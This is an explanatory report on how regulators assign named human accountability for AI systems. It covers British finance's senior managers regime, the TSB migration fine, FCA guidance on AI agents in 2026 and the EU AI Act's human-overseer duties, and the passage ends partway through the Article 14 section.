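# Named human accountability for AI systems: what regulators require and how it works in practice

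## What it means to make a named person accountable for an AI system

Named human accountability means choosing, before anything goes wrong, an individual who will answer for what an AI system does. This may be a particular person or whoever holds a certain office, such as a bank's chief risk officer. That person may work for the provider, which develops the system and supplies it under its own name, or for the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. If a hospital buys software to read X-rays, the hospital is the deployer and the company that makes the software is the provider. The system itself cannot take on the duty because, as *Don't Blame the Bot* (Trent, 2026) points out, nobody can fire it or call it before a regulator to explain itself.

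Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences for it. It differs from causing a harm, owing money for it or being blamed for it. Suppose a supplier adds nuts to a sauce, a school cook pours it without reading the new label, and a child with an allergy ends up in hospital. The supplier and the cook caused the harm. The catering company is legally liable, so a court can order it to pay the family. The parents blame the server who handed over the plate, though she had no way of knowing about the nuts. The catering manager, whose name is on the school's allergy plan, is accountable, even if she was not in the building. She has to answer when the head teacher asks who checks labels and why the check failed, and she may lose her job over the answer.

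In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Thompson (2014) similarly distinguished responsibility, which means having contributed to an outcome, from accountability, which means having to answer for it or suffer sanctions. He argued that accountability should match responsibility, because penalties do little to change behaviour when they fall on people who could not have acted differently.

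### Understanding, power and answerability

Regulators tend to look for a person who understands the system well enough to notice when it goes wrong, has the power to intervene, and must answer for the result. In FinTech Global's *What regulators will expect*, one industry executive said the US Federal Trade Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission want a "responsible person" who understands the system's logic well enough to override it or shut it down. Another said firms must keep ownership of outcomes. These are vendors' paraphrases, not the agencies' own words.

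A person accountable for an AI system needs to understand it well enough to judge its output. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argued that some oversight duties are impossible to perform, using the case of a hospital that installs software to find tumours from pixel patterns no human eye can pick out, then asks a doctor to verify each finding. The doctor may have every right to overrule the software, and she will face the complaint if a patient is harmed, but she has no basis for deciding when to overrule it, so the hospital gains little more than her signature. Missing records can cause the same problem. In November 2026, Ana Jankov and Piernot observed in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it would need.

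Bank staff supply a real example of a person without power. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers, among them five bankers and loan officers whose employers used automated underwriting. The software approved or refused the loan, and the employee then had to explain the outcome to the customer. The researchers call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry": the worker still answers for a decision that has moved to the machine. She has become a messenger. (With so few interviews, chosen for contrast, the study shows that such jobs exist and not how common they are.)

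A person who understands a system and has the power to stop it is not accountable for it unless they are also answerable for what it does. For example, a contractor who built a council's benefits software and still has the administrator's password may know the software thoroughly and be able to switch it off immediately. But she is not accountable for it if nobody can require her to explain why a family's payment stopped and she faces no consequences for never looking into it.

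Here, "standing" means a position that gives a person authority over a system and exposes them to sanctions. Lawyers also use the word for the right to bring a lawsuit, but this section does not use it in that sense. A chief executive has standing over every system in the company but may not understand any of them, while an engineer who understands one of them completely has no standing. This mismatch between standing and understanding causes much of the practical difficulty with naming people.

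### Why a person, when there is a company to fine

Large organisations spread decisions across so many people that it is hard to say who is responsible for them. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about the modern state, where many officials contribute in different ways to a single policy. Two usual responses are to hold the person at the top responsible or to hold the whole body responsible. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's conduct helped cause the outcome and whether she acted willingly, and then to examine her excuses one by one.

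AI systems also pass through many hands. One team collects the data, another trains the model, another company builds a product on it, a purchasing department buys the product and a local manager decides what to use it for. Fining the company avoids having to work out who was responsible for what. In his 2014 article, Thompson doesn't object to such fines in themselves, but he does object to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because then its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

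The most obvious reason to hold a named person accountable as well as the company is deterrence. If only the company is fined, the manager who approved the system may have already collected her bonus and left. A sanction against her personally can still affect her after she leaves, and is harder to treat as a routine business expense.

Regulators also need an explanation, and only people can give one. Thompson gives the example of the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. The commission found that agencies had not shared information or pooled their analysis, but it left out who had failed to do so. As a result, readers could not tell from its report which offices to redesign.

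The third reason is that a named person has a motive to prevent failures before they happen. Someone who knows she will answer for the hiring software in June has a motive to ask in January what the vendor tested. Thompson proposed building on this by designating overseers in advance, with a duty to monitor how an organisation works and get its defects fixed. If they neglect that duty, it is clear whom to blame, even when the eventual failure is the work of many hands. He conceded the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more. Many firms have not got that far with AI. *AI governance is becoming named accountability*, an article by a governance adviser in Corporate Compliance Insights, reported that plenty of organisations have an AI policy but nobody who could say, without checking, who answers for a given system.

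These arguments concern incentives. Thompson illustrated his with inquiries into three disasters, which make it plausible that naming an accountable person changes behaviour but cannot show how much.

### Approving actions and supervising agents

How much a named person can do depends on her role in the process. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes part in a particular decision, from a human "on the loop", who oversees the process as it runs. For example, a person in the loop approves a payment before it goes out, while a person on the loop watches payments go out automatically and can stop them. A human overseer, the person an organisation assigns to watch an AI system in use and to override or stop it, may have either role.

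Approval gives her a chance to prevent harm and records who approved the action. But she has to judge every action, and after four hundred correct payments she will probably approve the next one with little thought. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. Supervision takes less labour, but the damage may begin before she notices it, and people are bad at watching machines that nearly always work. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

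Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, consider human checks on individual outputs inadequate as the main safeguard for generative AI, according to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026). They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process.

The choice is starker with AI agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with software tools. In Trent's example, a programmer who wants a payroll file from ordinary software specifies the query, the validation rules and the destination, whereas an agent's user types "Resolve this ticket" and leaves the method open. The agent may then work through an action chain, a series of steps across several systems in which each step depends on the ones before. A complaint can lead to a refund and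 a changed customer record that no employee chose. Having a person approve every step would use up most of the time the agent saves. Lee and colleagues cite a scale of autonomy that ranks agents by the user's remaining role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The commercial appeal of agents lies towards the observer end.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for an AI system. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the traditional principle that a person is responsible for an action only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. This principle is easy to apply to ordinary machines. If a candle in normal use burns down a house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because knowing how to use a candle doesn't include knowing that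 it might explode.

Machines that keep learning while in use make it harder to hold a person responsible. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses those records to steer. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator never told it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on data it had gathered after landing. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible. Adding a supervisor does not always help. He thought a person could not supervise a machine that has better information than they do, or one that handles too many variables too quickly, such as a program running sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower.

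If Matthias is right, it is unjust to name a person as accountable for a system of this kind. Much depends on what she has to foresee, though. Matthias meant the machine's particular behaviour, and he did not think statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, answered the question of responsibility. In a 2014 article, Thompson requires less foresight of executives. They need not foresee a particular subordinate's particular mistake, because some patterns of fault are common enough that any competent official should expect them and take precautions.

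Thompson was writing about human subordinates, but the reasoning seems to apply to AI systems too. A manager can predict that loan software will wrongly refuse some customers, even if she cannot predict which ones, and she can decide whether they get an appeal. The decision to deploy the software and the choice of safeguards fall outside Matthias's gap, though an individual error may fall within it. At least one regulator takes a similar view of AI agents. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson of the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, as saying that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

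### When a name stands in for control

A more practical objection is that naming someone is easy. In September 2026 an article on an expert panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group advised companies to "name a human accountable for every decision", and also to govern the whole system of developers, deployers and users around an agent. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) noted a tension between the two, since a company can produce a name much more easily than it can sort out that wider system. The person named may be the nearest employee, who signed off on something she did not design and had little power to stop. Crootof and colleagues include "warm body" roles in their list of the jobs humans do around algorithms, and Htin uses the term for operators who lack any influence over the result.

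The blog post takes its title from *Moral Crumple Zones* by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), which describes how the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control. A crumple zone is the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the person protects the technology's reputation instead.

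One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the automation could no longer work normally and handed primary control to the pilots, with fewer protections than usual. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing, and for a while one pushed while the other pulled. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and mentioned further down that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

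Elish argues that, whatever mistakes the crew made, the rules left nowhere else to place the fault. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failure in the handover can only count as the pilot's. American aviation law also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. The pilot's office therefore makes them the named person, fully answerable for an aircraft they only partly control.

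Blame does not always fall this way. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because months of inquiry had traced the fault before the story broke, and partly because the technicians could not see the malfunction. Her study also concerns public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, rather than court decisions. The objection is therefore strongest when the named person lacks understanding or power. Crootof and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should regulate the human and the machine as a combined system, rather than add a person and hope that is enough.

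### Three legal patterns

Some laws make an executive accountable. In British finance, a senior manager approved by the regulator answers for a defined part of the firm, including the AI in it. Her authority is hard to dispute, but she doesn't work closely with the software, so her understanding of it depends on what other people tell her.

Other laws assign oversight to someone who works closely with the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems, and Crootof and colleagues report more than forty American government policies that require some kind of human oversight or involvement. Htin also cites a Californian proposal that would require human approval before an AI system acts on critical infrastructure. An overseer can see what the system is doing but may be junior, and Htin complains that such laws require someone to be present without ensuring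 that they can do the job.

Under the remaining pattern, only the organisation is liable. Software Architecture Gathering's *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability* (2026), a conference abstract, gives two examples. AB 316, a Californian law in force since 1 January 2026, stops deployers from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due for implementation by December 2026, applies strict liability to defective software, so a victim need not prove carelessness. Htin adds that the directive lets a court presume that an AI system caused the harm when the system is too complex for the victim to show how it did. A rule that requires a named legal person can also fit this pattern, because a company is a legal person in law. The Law Society of Ireland's *British AI plans require named 'legal person'* (2022)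 reported such a proposal from the British government, under which every AI system would have an identified legal person responsible for it.

Organisational liability suits victims, because companies can usually pay, and it spares the last employee in the chain. But it does not oblige any individual to explain what happened, and it works only against organisations that the law reaches. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that major gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

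## British finance: the senior manager who answers for AI

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime already requires banks, insurers and investment firms to name the executives who answer for each part of the business, whatever technology that part uses. Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis because regulators had found it hard to hold individual bankers to account. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and now also covers insurers and most other financial firms.

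Two regulators run the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers, while the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. Senior managers need approval from the regulator. For less senior staff who could still do serious harm, such as mortgage advisers, the employer must certify each year that they are fit for the job.

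### From approval to sanction

Suppose a bank wants to appoint a new head of consumer lending, in a post that needs the regulator's approval. The bank first checks that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound. It then applies to the regulator, which can refuse approval or attach conditions to it.

The bank sends a statement of responsibilities with the application, listing the parts of the business she will answer for. It has to keep the statement up to date, and it also keeps a map of how its senior managers' responsibilities fit together. If the loan-approval software goes wrong, the regulator can look up which senior manager's area it was in at the time.

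Once in post, a senior manager has a duty of responsibility. The regulators can act against her if her firm breaks a regulatory requirement in her area and she did not take the steps they could reasonably expect of her to prevent the breach or stop it continuing, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. An unhappy customer or a failed project is not enough on its own for a sanction under this duty.

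To hold a bank's senior manager responsible for a breach in her area, the regulator has to prove that she failed to take reasonable steps. A 2013 Act would have required her to show that she had taken them, but Parliament dropped that rule in 2016 before regulators had used it. The change matters for AI because the evidence is often poor. If nobody can reconstruct why a model refused two thousand loans, the regulator may struggle to show what the manager should have done differently. She would still be wise to keep records of what she asked and was told, since investigators will want to see them.

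The regulators can also rely on their conduct rules, which apply to her personally. One requires her to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business is controlled effectively, and another, Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, that it complies with regulatory requirements. A third lets her delegate only to an appropriate person, whose work she must oversee. An AI agent is not a person, so giving it a task presumably leaves her responsibility unchanged.

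If the regulator proves its case against a senior manager, it can fine her any amount it considers appropriate, censure her publicly, suspend her, withdraw her approval or ban her from the industry. FCA rules forbid her employer to pay the fine. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can also face up to seven years in prison, if she knew of the risk and her conduct fell far below a reasonable standard.

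### Why no senior manager is in charge of AI

Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* describes several options the FCA consulted on for covering AI under this system. The FCA could require every firm to make one senior manager responsible for AI, add AI to the statements of existing managers, or publish guidance on what reasonable steps mean when a firm uses AI. The FCA and PRA later told Parliament that they saw no need for a dedicated role.

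Their general reason is that they don't want special rules for AI. In its account of its approach, the FCA argues that existing frameworks already reduce many of the risks, and that firms need the flexibility to adapt as the technology changes. (Trading algorithms are an exception, with specific controls of their own.)

There is also a practical argument against a single AI manager. A bank may use AI to assess loans, answer complaints, detect fraud and write code. One executive could hardly run all those activities, and appointing one would give everyone else an excuse. The head of lending, who alone decides whom the bank lends to and on what terms, could say that the loan software was the AI manager's problem.

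The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects that, without a dedicated role for AI, attention will fall on the chief operations officer (SMF24 in the regulators' numbering), who normally has charge of technology, and the chief risk officer (SMF4), who oversees risk controls. But it thinks other senior managers are unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to those two. If software wrongly rejects valid complaints, for example, the executive in charge of complaints may also have to answer for it.

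This keeps responsibility with people who have real authority over the work, but it also brings back the problem of many hands at the top of the firm. Three executives may each plausibly claim that another should have caught the fault. The executive with the most authority over complaints may also know less than the others about the model that handles them.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

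The closest precedent for a manager in that position is the case of Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, which did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system over a weekend. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed almost immediately, and the disruption affected all 550 branches. The PRA fined Abarca five years later. Its *Final Notice* (2023) describes in detail what a regulator expects from an executive who depends on technology that other companies build.

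TSB had been renting its systems from Lloyds, its former parent. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move TSB to a version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB hired Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, to design, build and run the new system, and SABIS hired outside vendors. Abarca knew SABIS well because he had been chief executive of its Spanish company before he joined TSB.

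His statement of responsibilities made him responsible for the bank's information technology and for designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's register of material risks listed him as the owner of the risk that migration would cause instability and harm customers.

TSB had planned to migrate in November 2017, but the project ran late and Abarca played a key part in postponing the migration. The new plan put much more weight on testing, but the work soon fell behind again, and TSB departed from parts of the testing plan to keep to its date. Some services had already gone live on the new platform and run into problems.

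On 5 April 2018 SABIS told TSB in a letter that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS was relying on confirmations it had received, or still expected, from its most important vendors. Abarca then wrote an attestation for the memorandum that recommended going ahead. In one paragraph he stated that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied its letter could be relied on. He did not explain why or attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it.

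The PRA objected that the letter and the vendors' confirmations were partly statements of good intention or expectation. Such statements do not show that a vendor is ready. The vendors had also added caveats, and Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined their confirmations critically before passing on the assurances.

According to the PRA, he should have made sure he or his team got enough assurance from SABIS. He should also have had TSB formally reassess the supplier's ability to deliver, especially after the trouble with the early services, and considered what those problems implied for the work still to come. He could not rely on the vendors' contracts meeting the PRA's outsourcing rules. The PRA concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job.

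It accepted that he and TSB believed throughout that they would not migrate until they were ready, and it didn't accuse him of bad faith. His failing was to take someone else's word that they were ready.

The PRA set Abarca's fine at £116,600 and reduced it by 30 per cent, to £81,620, because he settled early. The bank had already paid a joint penalty of £48.65 million to the two regulators, according to the Bank of England, roughly six hundred times Abarca's fine. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

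The case applies fairly easily to a bank that buys an AI model. The model's provider may depend on a cloud company and several data suppliers, and a senior manager who accepts the provider's assurance that the model has "passed safety testing" is in a similar position to Abarca. She should ask what the tests measured, which are unfinished and whether anyone outside the provider has looked at the results.

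A senior manager who answers for AI at a small lender has a harder job than Abarca had at TSB. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB, so Abarca had a better chance of getting an answer than a small lender has with a large AI company. The migration also had a date by which the system had to be ready, whereas an AI model may behave differently after launch, when the provider updates it or customers start using it in new ways.

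### What regulators told managers in 2026

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, concluded that regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. The committee wanted stress tests for shocks that AI might cause in markets, and closer oversight of the big AI and cloud companies on which banks depend. It also asked the FCA to publish practical guidance on senior managers' accountability by the end of the year. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), this guidance should include how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee.

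According to Addleshaw Goddard's account of the committee's evidence, some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools, particularly the risk to consumers, and there were signs that fear of personal liability was discouraging firms from adopting AI at all. Vague rules may therefore make some firms too cautious and others not cautious enough. A week after the report, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) described legal experts' calls for the FCA to fill gaps that could leave managers answerable for AI failings.

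The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA replied to the committee in April. The Treasury agreed that safe adoption of AI offered significant opportunities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Reforms to the senior managers regime came the same month, following consultations in 2025 on making it less burdensome to administer. The reforms did not settle what "reasonable steps" meant for AI, and firms were still asking in July.

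#### The Mills Review

The Mills Review, an FCA study led by Sheldon Mills of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, came out in July. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) sets out the review's scale of autonomy, which runs from "operator" to "observer", like the one Lee and colleagues cite.

In insurance, for example, a claims handler acting as an operator asks the software to summarise a file and then decides the claim herself. Further along the scale, she works through the file with the software and consults it on what to do. As an approver, she accepts or rejects a proposed payment. As an observer, she watches figures on a screen while the software pays claims within limits set in advance. Mills found that most firms were still near the operator end, but expected them to move towards the observer end.

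He warned that this could make it harder for the regulator to identify a "de facto responsible individual", meaning the person who was responsible in practice. The regime already keeps statements of who is responsible for what, but these only identify whose area a failure occurred in. The regulator must still show what that person did wrong. Suppose an executive approves a claims model in March. By September the provider has updated it twice and the weather has changed the mix of claims, so the model now rejects valid claims for storm damage. The executive approved a model that worked, an engineer accepted the updates, and the team watching the figures had not been told to check storm claims. It is hard to identify the decision that caused the harm, even though the statement names the executive.

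Mills also thought that senior managers might find it harder to exercise "meaningful human control", or to prove that they had. He advised firms to keep monitoring models after launch and to keep records that let them reconstruct how a decision was made. The freedom an AI system gets should depend on the risk of the activity and on whether the firm can reverse a mistake. He recommended adapting the existing framework and did not propose new rules for AI.

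He observes that a firm that cannot tell who would pay for a loss caused by another company's agent will probably demand that a human confirm every step of the transaction. Firms therefore have a commercial reason to settle who is responsible before they deploy agents.

#### The October examples

On 19 October the FCA published good and poor examples of how firms use AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws them from supervision, discussions with industry and programmes in which firms test AI under FCA oversight. The examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The law firm advised financial firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples, have evidence ready and expect more scrutiny.

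The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). The TSB case involved a similar fault.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. He has a point, because examples of good practice don't show how far a manager can fall short of them before her conduct becomes unreasonable. If one bank tests its chatbot weekly and the FCA approves, a manager whose bank tests monthly still doesn't know whether she is in breach.

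The committee had asked what level of assurance senior managers need, and the FCA's preference for flexibility is a partial answer. A rule that required weekly tests would be excessive for a tool that sorts post and far too lax for one that moves money. It would also tempt managers to treat the weekly test as sufficient. Still, senior managers could reasonably want a fuller answer before they approve a system.

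#### The November statement on agents

On 24 November, after a joint statement on AI agents with three other British regulators, the FCA set out its expectations for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they build it or buy it. They should be able to show that they understand how autonomous it is, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

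Firms also have to prepare for agents that belong to their customers. Suppose software acting for an account holder sends a bank an instruction to move £8,000. The bank needs to be able to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. It must also decide how the customer can get help if the payment was a mistake. The FCA asked firms to consider whether they should accept such payments, and what liability they would take on if they did. The senior manager in charge of payments has to make that decision before the first instruction arrives.

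Technology companies have also been warned that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation if their agents carry out regulated activities, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. Authorisation matters for individual accountability because a company outside the regulated sector has no approved senior managers for the FCA to pursue.

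A few days later, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported further examples of good and poor practice, with the message that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

By the end of November, a senior manager knew what to ask about an agent, but she could not point to a passage specifying how much she had to understand or when the controls were good enough. The most practical list of steps comes from Addleshaw Goddard, which wrote before most of these publications and worked largely from past enforcement cases. It suggests that a manager find out where her area really uses AI, check how the firm's responsibility map covers it, look at the safeguards around approval and performance, and respond quickly when something goes wrong.

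### A tool that fails one customer in twenty

Addleshaw Goddard also devised a hypothetical case to show where the regime becomes uncertain. A senior manager approves an AI tool that makes decisions about customers. It did well in a pilot and made decisions much faster. Advisers warn her that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases because of limitations that nobody can yet remove, so she adds imperfect safeguards. After launch, the average wait falls from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95 per cent of cases, but in the other 5 per cent the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

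The law firm sees strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the present rules. Under FCA guidance on the conduct rules, culpability depends on whether a person's conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. She used the tool deliberately but did not choose to harm anyone. She also had evidence that it worked, took advice and acted on the warning.

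Rejecting the tool would also have had drawbacks. The old process left every customer waiting a month, which matters if they are claiming for flooded homes. If every serious failure led to a sanction, sensible managers would refuse any tool that might fail, even one that made fewer mistakes than their staff.

The first point against her is that she knew from the warning that the tool might fail some customers. Nobody could remove its limitations, but she could have declined to use it or used it for fewer decisions. Thompson's argument about known patterns of fault therefore counts against her. The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Faster payments to some families do little for those whose valid claims the software refused.

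The 95 per cent figure is also less impressive than it looks, because those customers would have got the same result anyway, only later. If the tool handles 10,000 claims a year, the manager has saved 9,500 people about four weeks each, while 500 have suffered serious harm that most would presumably have avoided under the old process.

A regulator would need to know more about the pilot. If it covered only 20 claims, a tool with a 5 per cent failure rate had about a 36 per cent chance of showing no failures. With 200 claims, that chance drops below one in 20,000, assuming the pilot claims resembled the later ones. So if a large pilot of such a tool revealed no problem, it probably used unusually easy claims, or measured speed and did too little to check the answers. A manager can ask how the claims were chosen and how the answers were checked without understanding how the model works.

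How long she let the failures go on also matters, because her duty covers breaches that continue as well as those that begin. At 10,000 claims a year, the tool harms roughly ten people a week. If she notices and suspends it within a fortnight, it will have harmed about twenty people, compared with about 250 if she waits six months for a scheduled review. If most of the failures involved customers with irregular incomes, she could also have sent those cases back to human staff and kept the tool for everyone else.

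On the facts given, her approval alone looks like a weak basis for a sanction. The case would be much stronger if she had accepted a poor pilot or reacted slowly. This fits the TSB decision, in which the PRA criticised Abarca for what he failed to verify and did not treat the failed migration as proof of fault.

Addleshaw Goddard also warns that detailed checks may be unrealistic when a provider keeps the workings of its model secret. The TSB case suggests that a regulator would not accept the provider's assurance instead. The manager can still test the tool on old claims whose correct outcomes she knows, and if the provider won't allow that, she has a good reason not to buy the tool.

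### How many firms name someone

Every two years, the Bank of England and the FCA survey financial firms about their use of AI. In the 2024 survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84 per cent of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework, and 72 per cent said their executive leadership was accountable for particular uses of AI. Most firms reported three or more accountable persons or bodies.

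These figures are less reassuring than they appear. Someone can be accountable for the framework, meaning the firm's general policies and controls, without knowing that the claims department has bought a chatbot. The count also includes bodies such as committees, which can approve a system but which a regulator can't ban from the industry. Where three people or bodies share accountability, the firm still has to decide which of them will answer for a given failure.

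The newest edition of the survey came out on 26 October 2026 and covered 196 firms, of which 105 answered every question. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of those 105 had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. But only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and about half reported periodic reviews. If the FCA asked about a faulty model, a senior manager at a firm without ongoing monitoring could produce a policy but might have no record of how the model had behaved since launch.

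In 2026, outside companies also supplied 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35 per cent two years earlier. Many senior managers therefore face Abarca's problem of judging a supplier's work.

AI agents were already common, though few had much freedom. Eighty per cent of the firms that answered the full survey had deployed them, mostly to support human decisions. Some 46 per cent had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22 per cent had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2 per cent had agents that could start and complete actions with limited real-time human involvement. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as making payments or executing trades. The regulators cautioned that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

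### Reviewing decisions one at a time

For now, many firms can answer questions about control by pointing to an employee who approves what the software proposes. The officials in Risk.net's report doubt this is enough. The Financial Stability Board's 2026 wording gives a useful test of when a human check is worth having: the person needs the ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

An employee who approves 400 insurance decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough to read the software's summary but not the customer's file. If the summary leaves out a medical report, she has no way of noticing, so she lacks the ability to intervene, however conscientious she is. She lacks the authority to intervene if a supervisor routinely reverses her rejections.

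A reviewer's incentives are easier to overlook. If her employer measures her by the number of cases she clears, each objection lowers her score, while a wrong approval may not come to light for months, if ever. She will learn to approve cases, and her firm can truthfully tell the FCA that a human reviewed every decision, even though the reviews changed almost nothing.

Mills also questioned whether a human in the loop could really challenge the software. He suggested that firms decide where they need human approval, what the reviewer should see and how to record her objections. Routine actions that are easy to reverse could run with less human involvement, which would leave reviewers more time for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

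The senior manager is responsible for those choices. The employee with 72 seconds cannot give herself more time or change how the firm measures her work, but the senior manager who runs the department can do both. The manager can also check how often reviewers disagree with the software and find out why a team has approved 5,000 decisions in a row. If she never checks, a regulator could reasonably ask her what purpose the reviewers served.

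## The EU AI Act: the human overseer of a high-risk system

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign a human overseer who can understand the system, overrule it and stop it. The overseer works directly with the system, whereas British financial regulators look first to an executive, who may know little about the software in her area. The EU postponed the overseer duties in July 2026, and they will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

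### Which systems need an overseer

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale, as some medical devices do. It can also serve one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

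A supermarket chain that buys software to rank job applicants is therefore using a high-risk system. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task. Software that files applications by vacancy would probably qualify for this exception. The ranking software would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider makes this assessment itself but must document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request.

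Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from the high-risk list. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that human involvement cannot change the provider's intended purpose for a system. Otherwise, a company could avoid the Act's human oversight duty by promising minimal human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose assistant's intended purpose if the provider markets it as suitable for almost anything. A provider cannot avoid this by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its advertisements show recruiters using the product. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, the draft treats agents similarly when they coordinate linked actions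 for a high-risk purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The supermarket's recruiter shows what each involves.

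The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. She might need to know, for instance, that the software was tested mostly on full-time staff and misjudges people with gaps in their careers. She also needs to notice if it starts rejecting nearly everyone from one district. She can't see that by reading applications one at a time, so the provider would have to give her figures for the whole batch.

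The overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest item on the list, since a provider could arguably satisfy it with a training slide, and knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance.

The overseer must be able to interpret the system's output correctly. If recruitment software gives an applicant a score of 82, the recruiter overseeing it has to know whether that is a predicted chance of success in the job or a measure of how closely the applicant resembles existing staff. A measure of resemblance would tell her little about whether the applicant can do the work.

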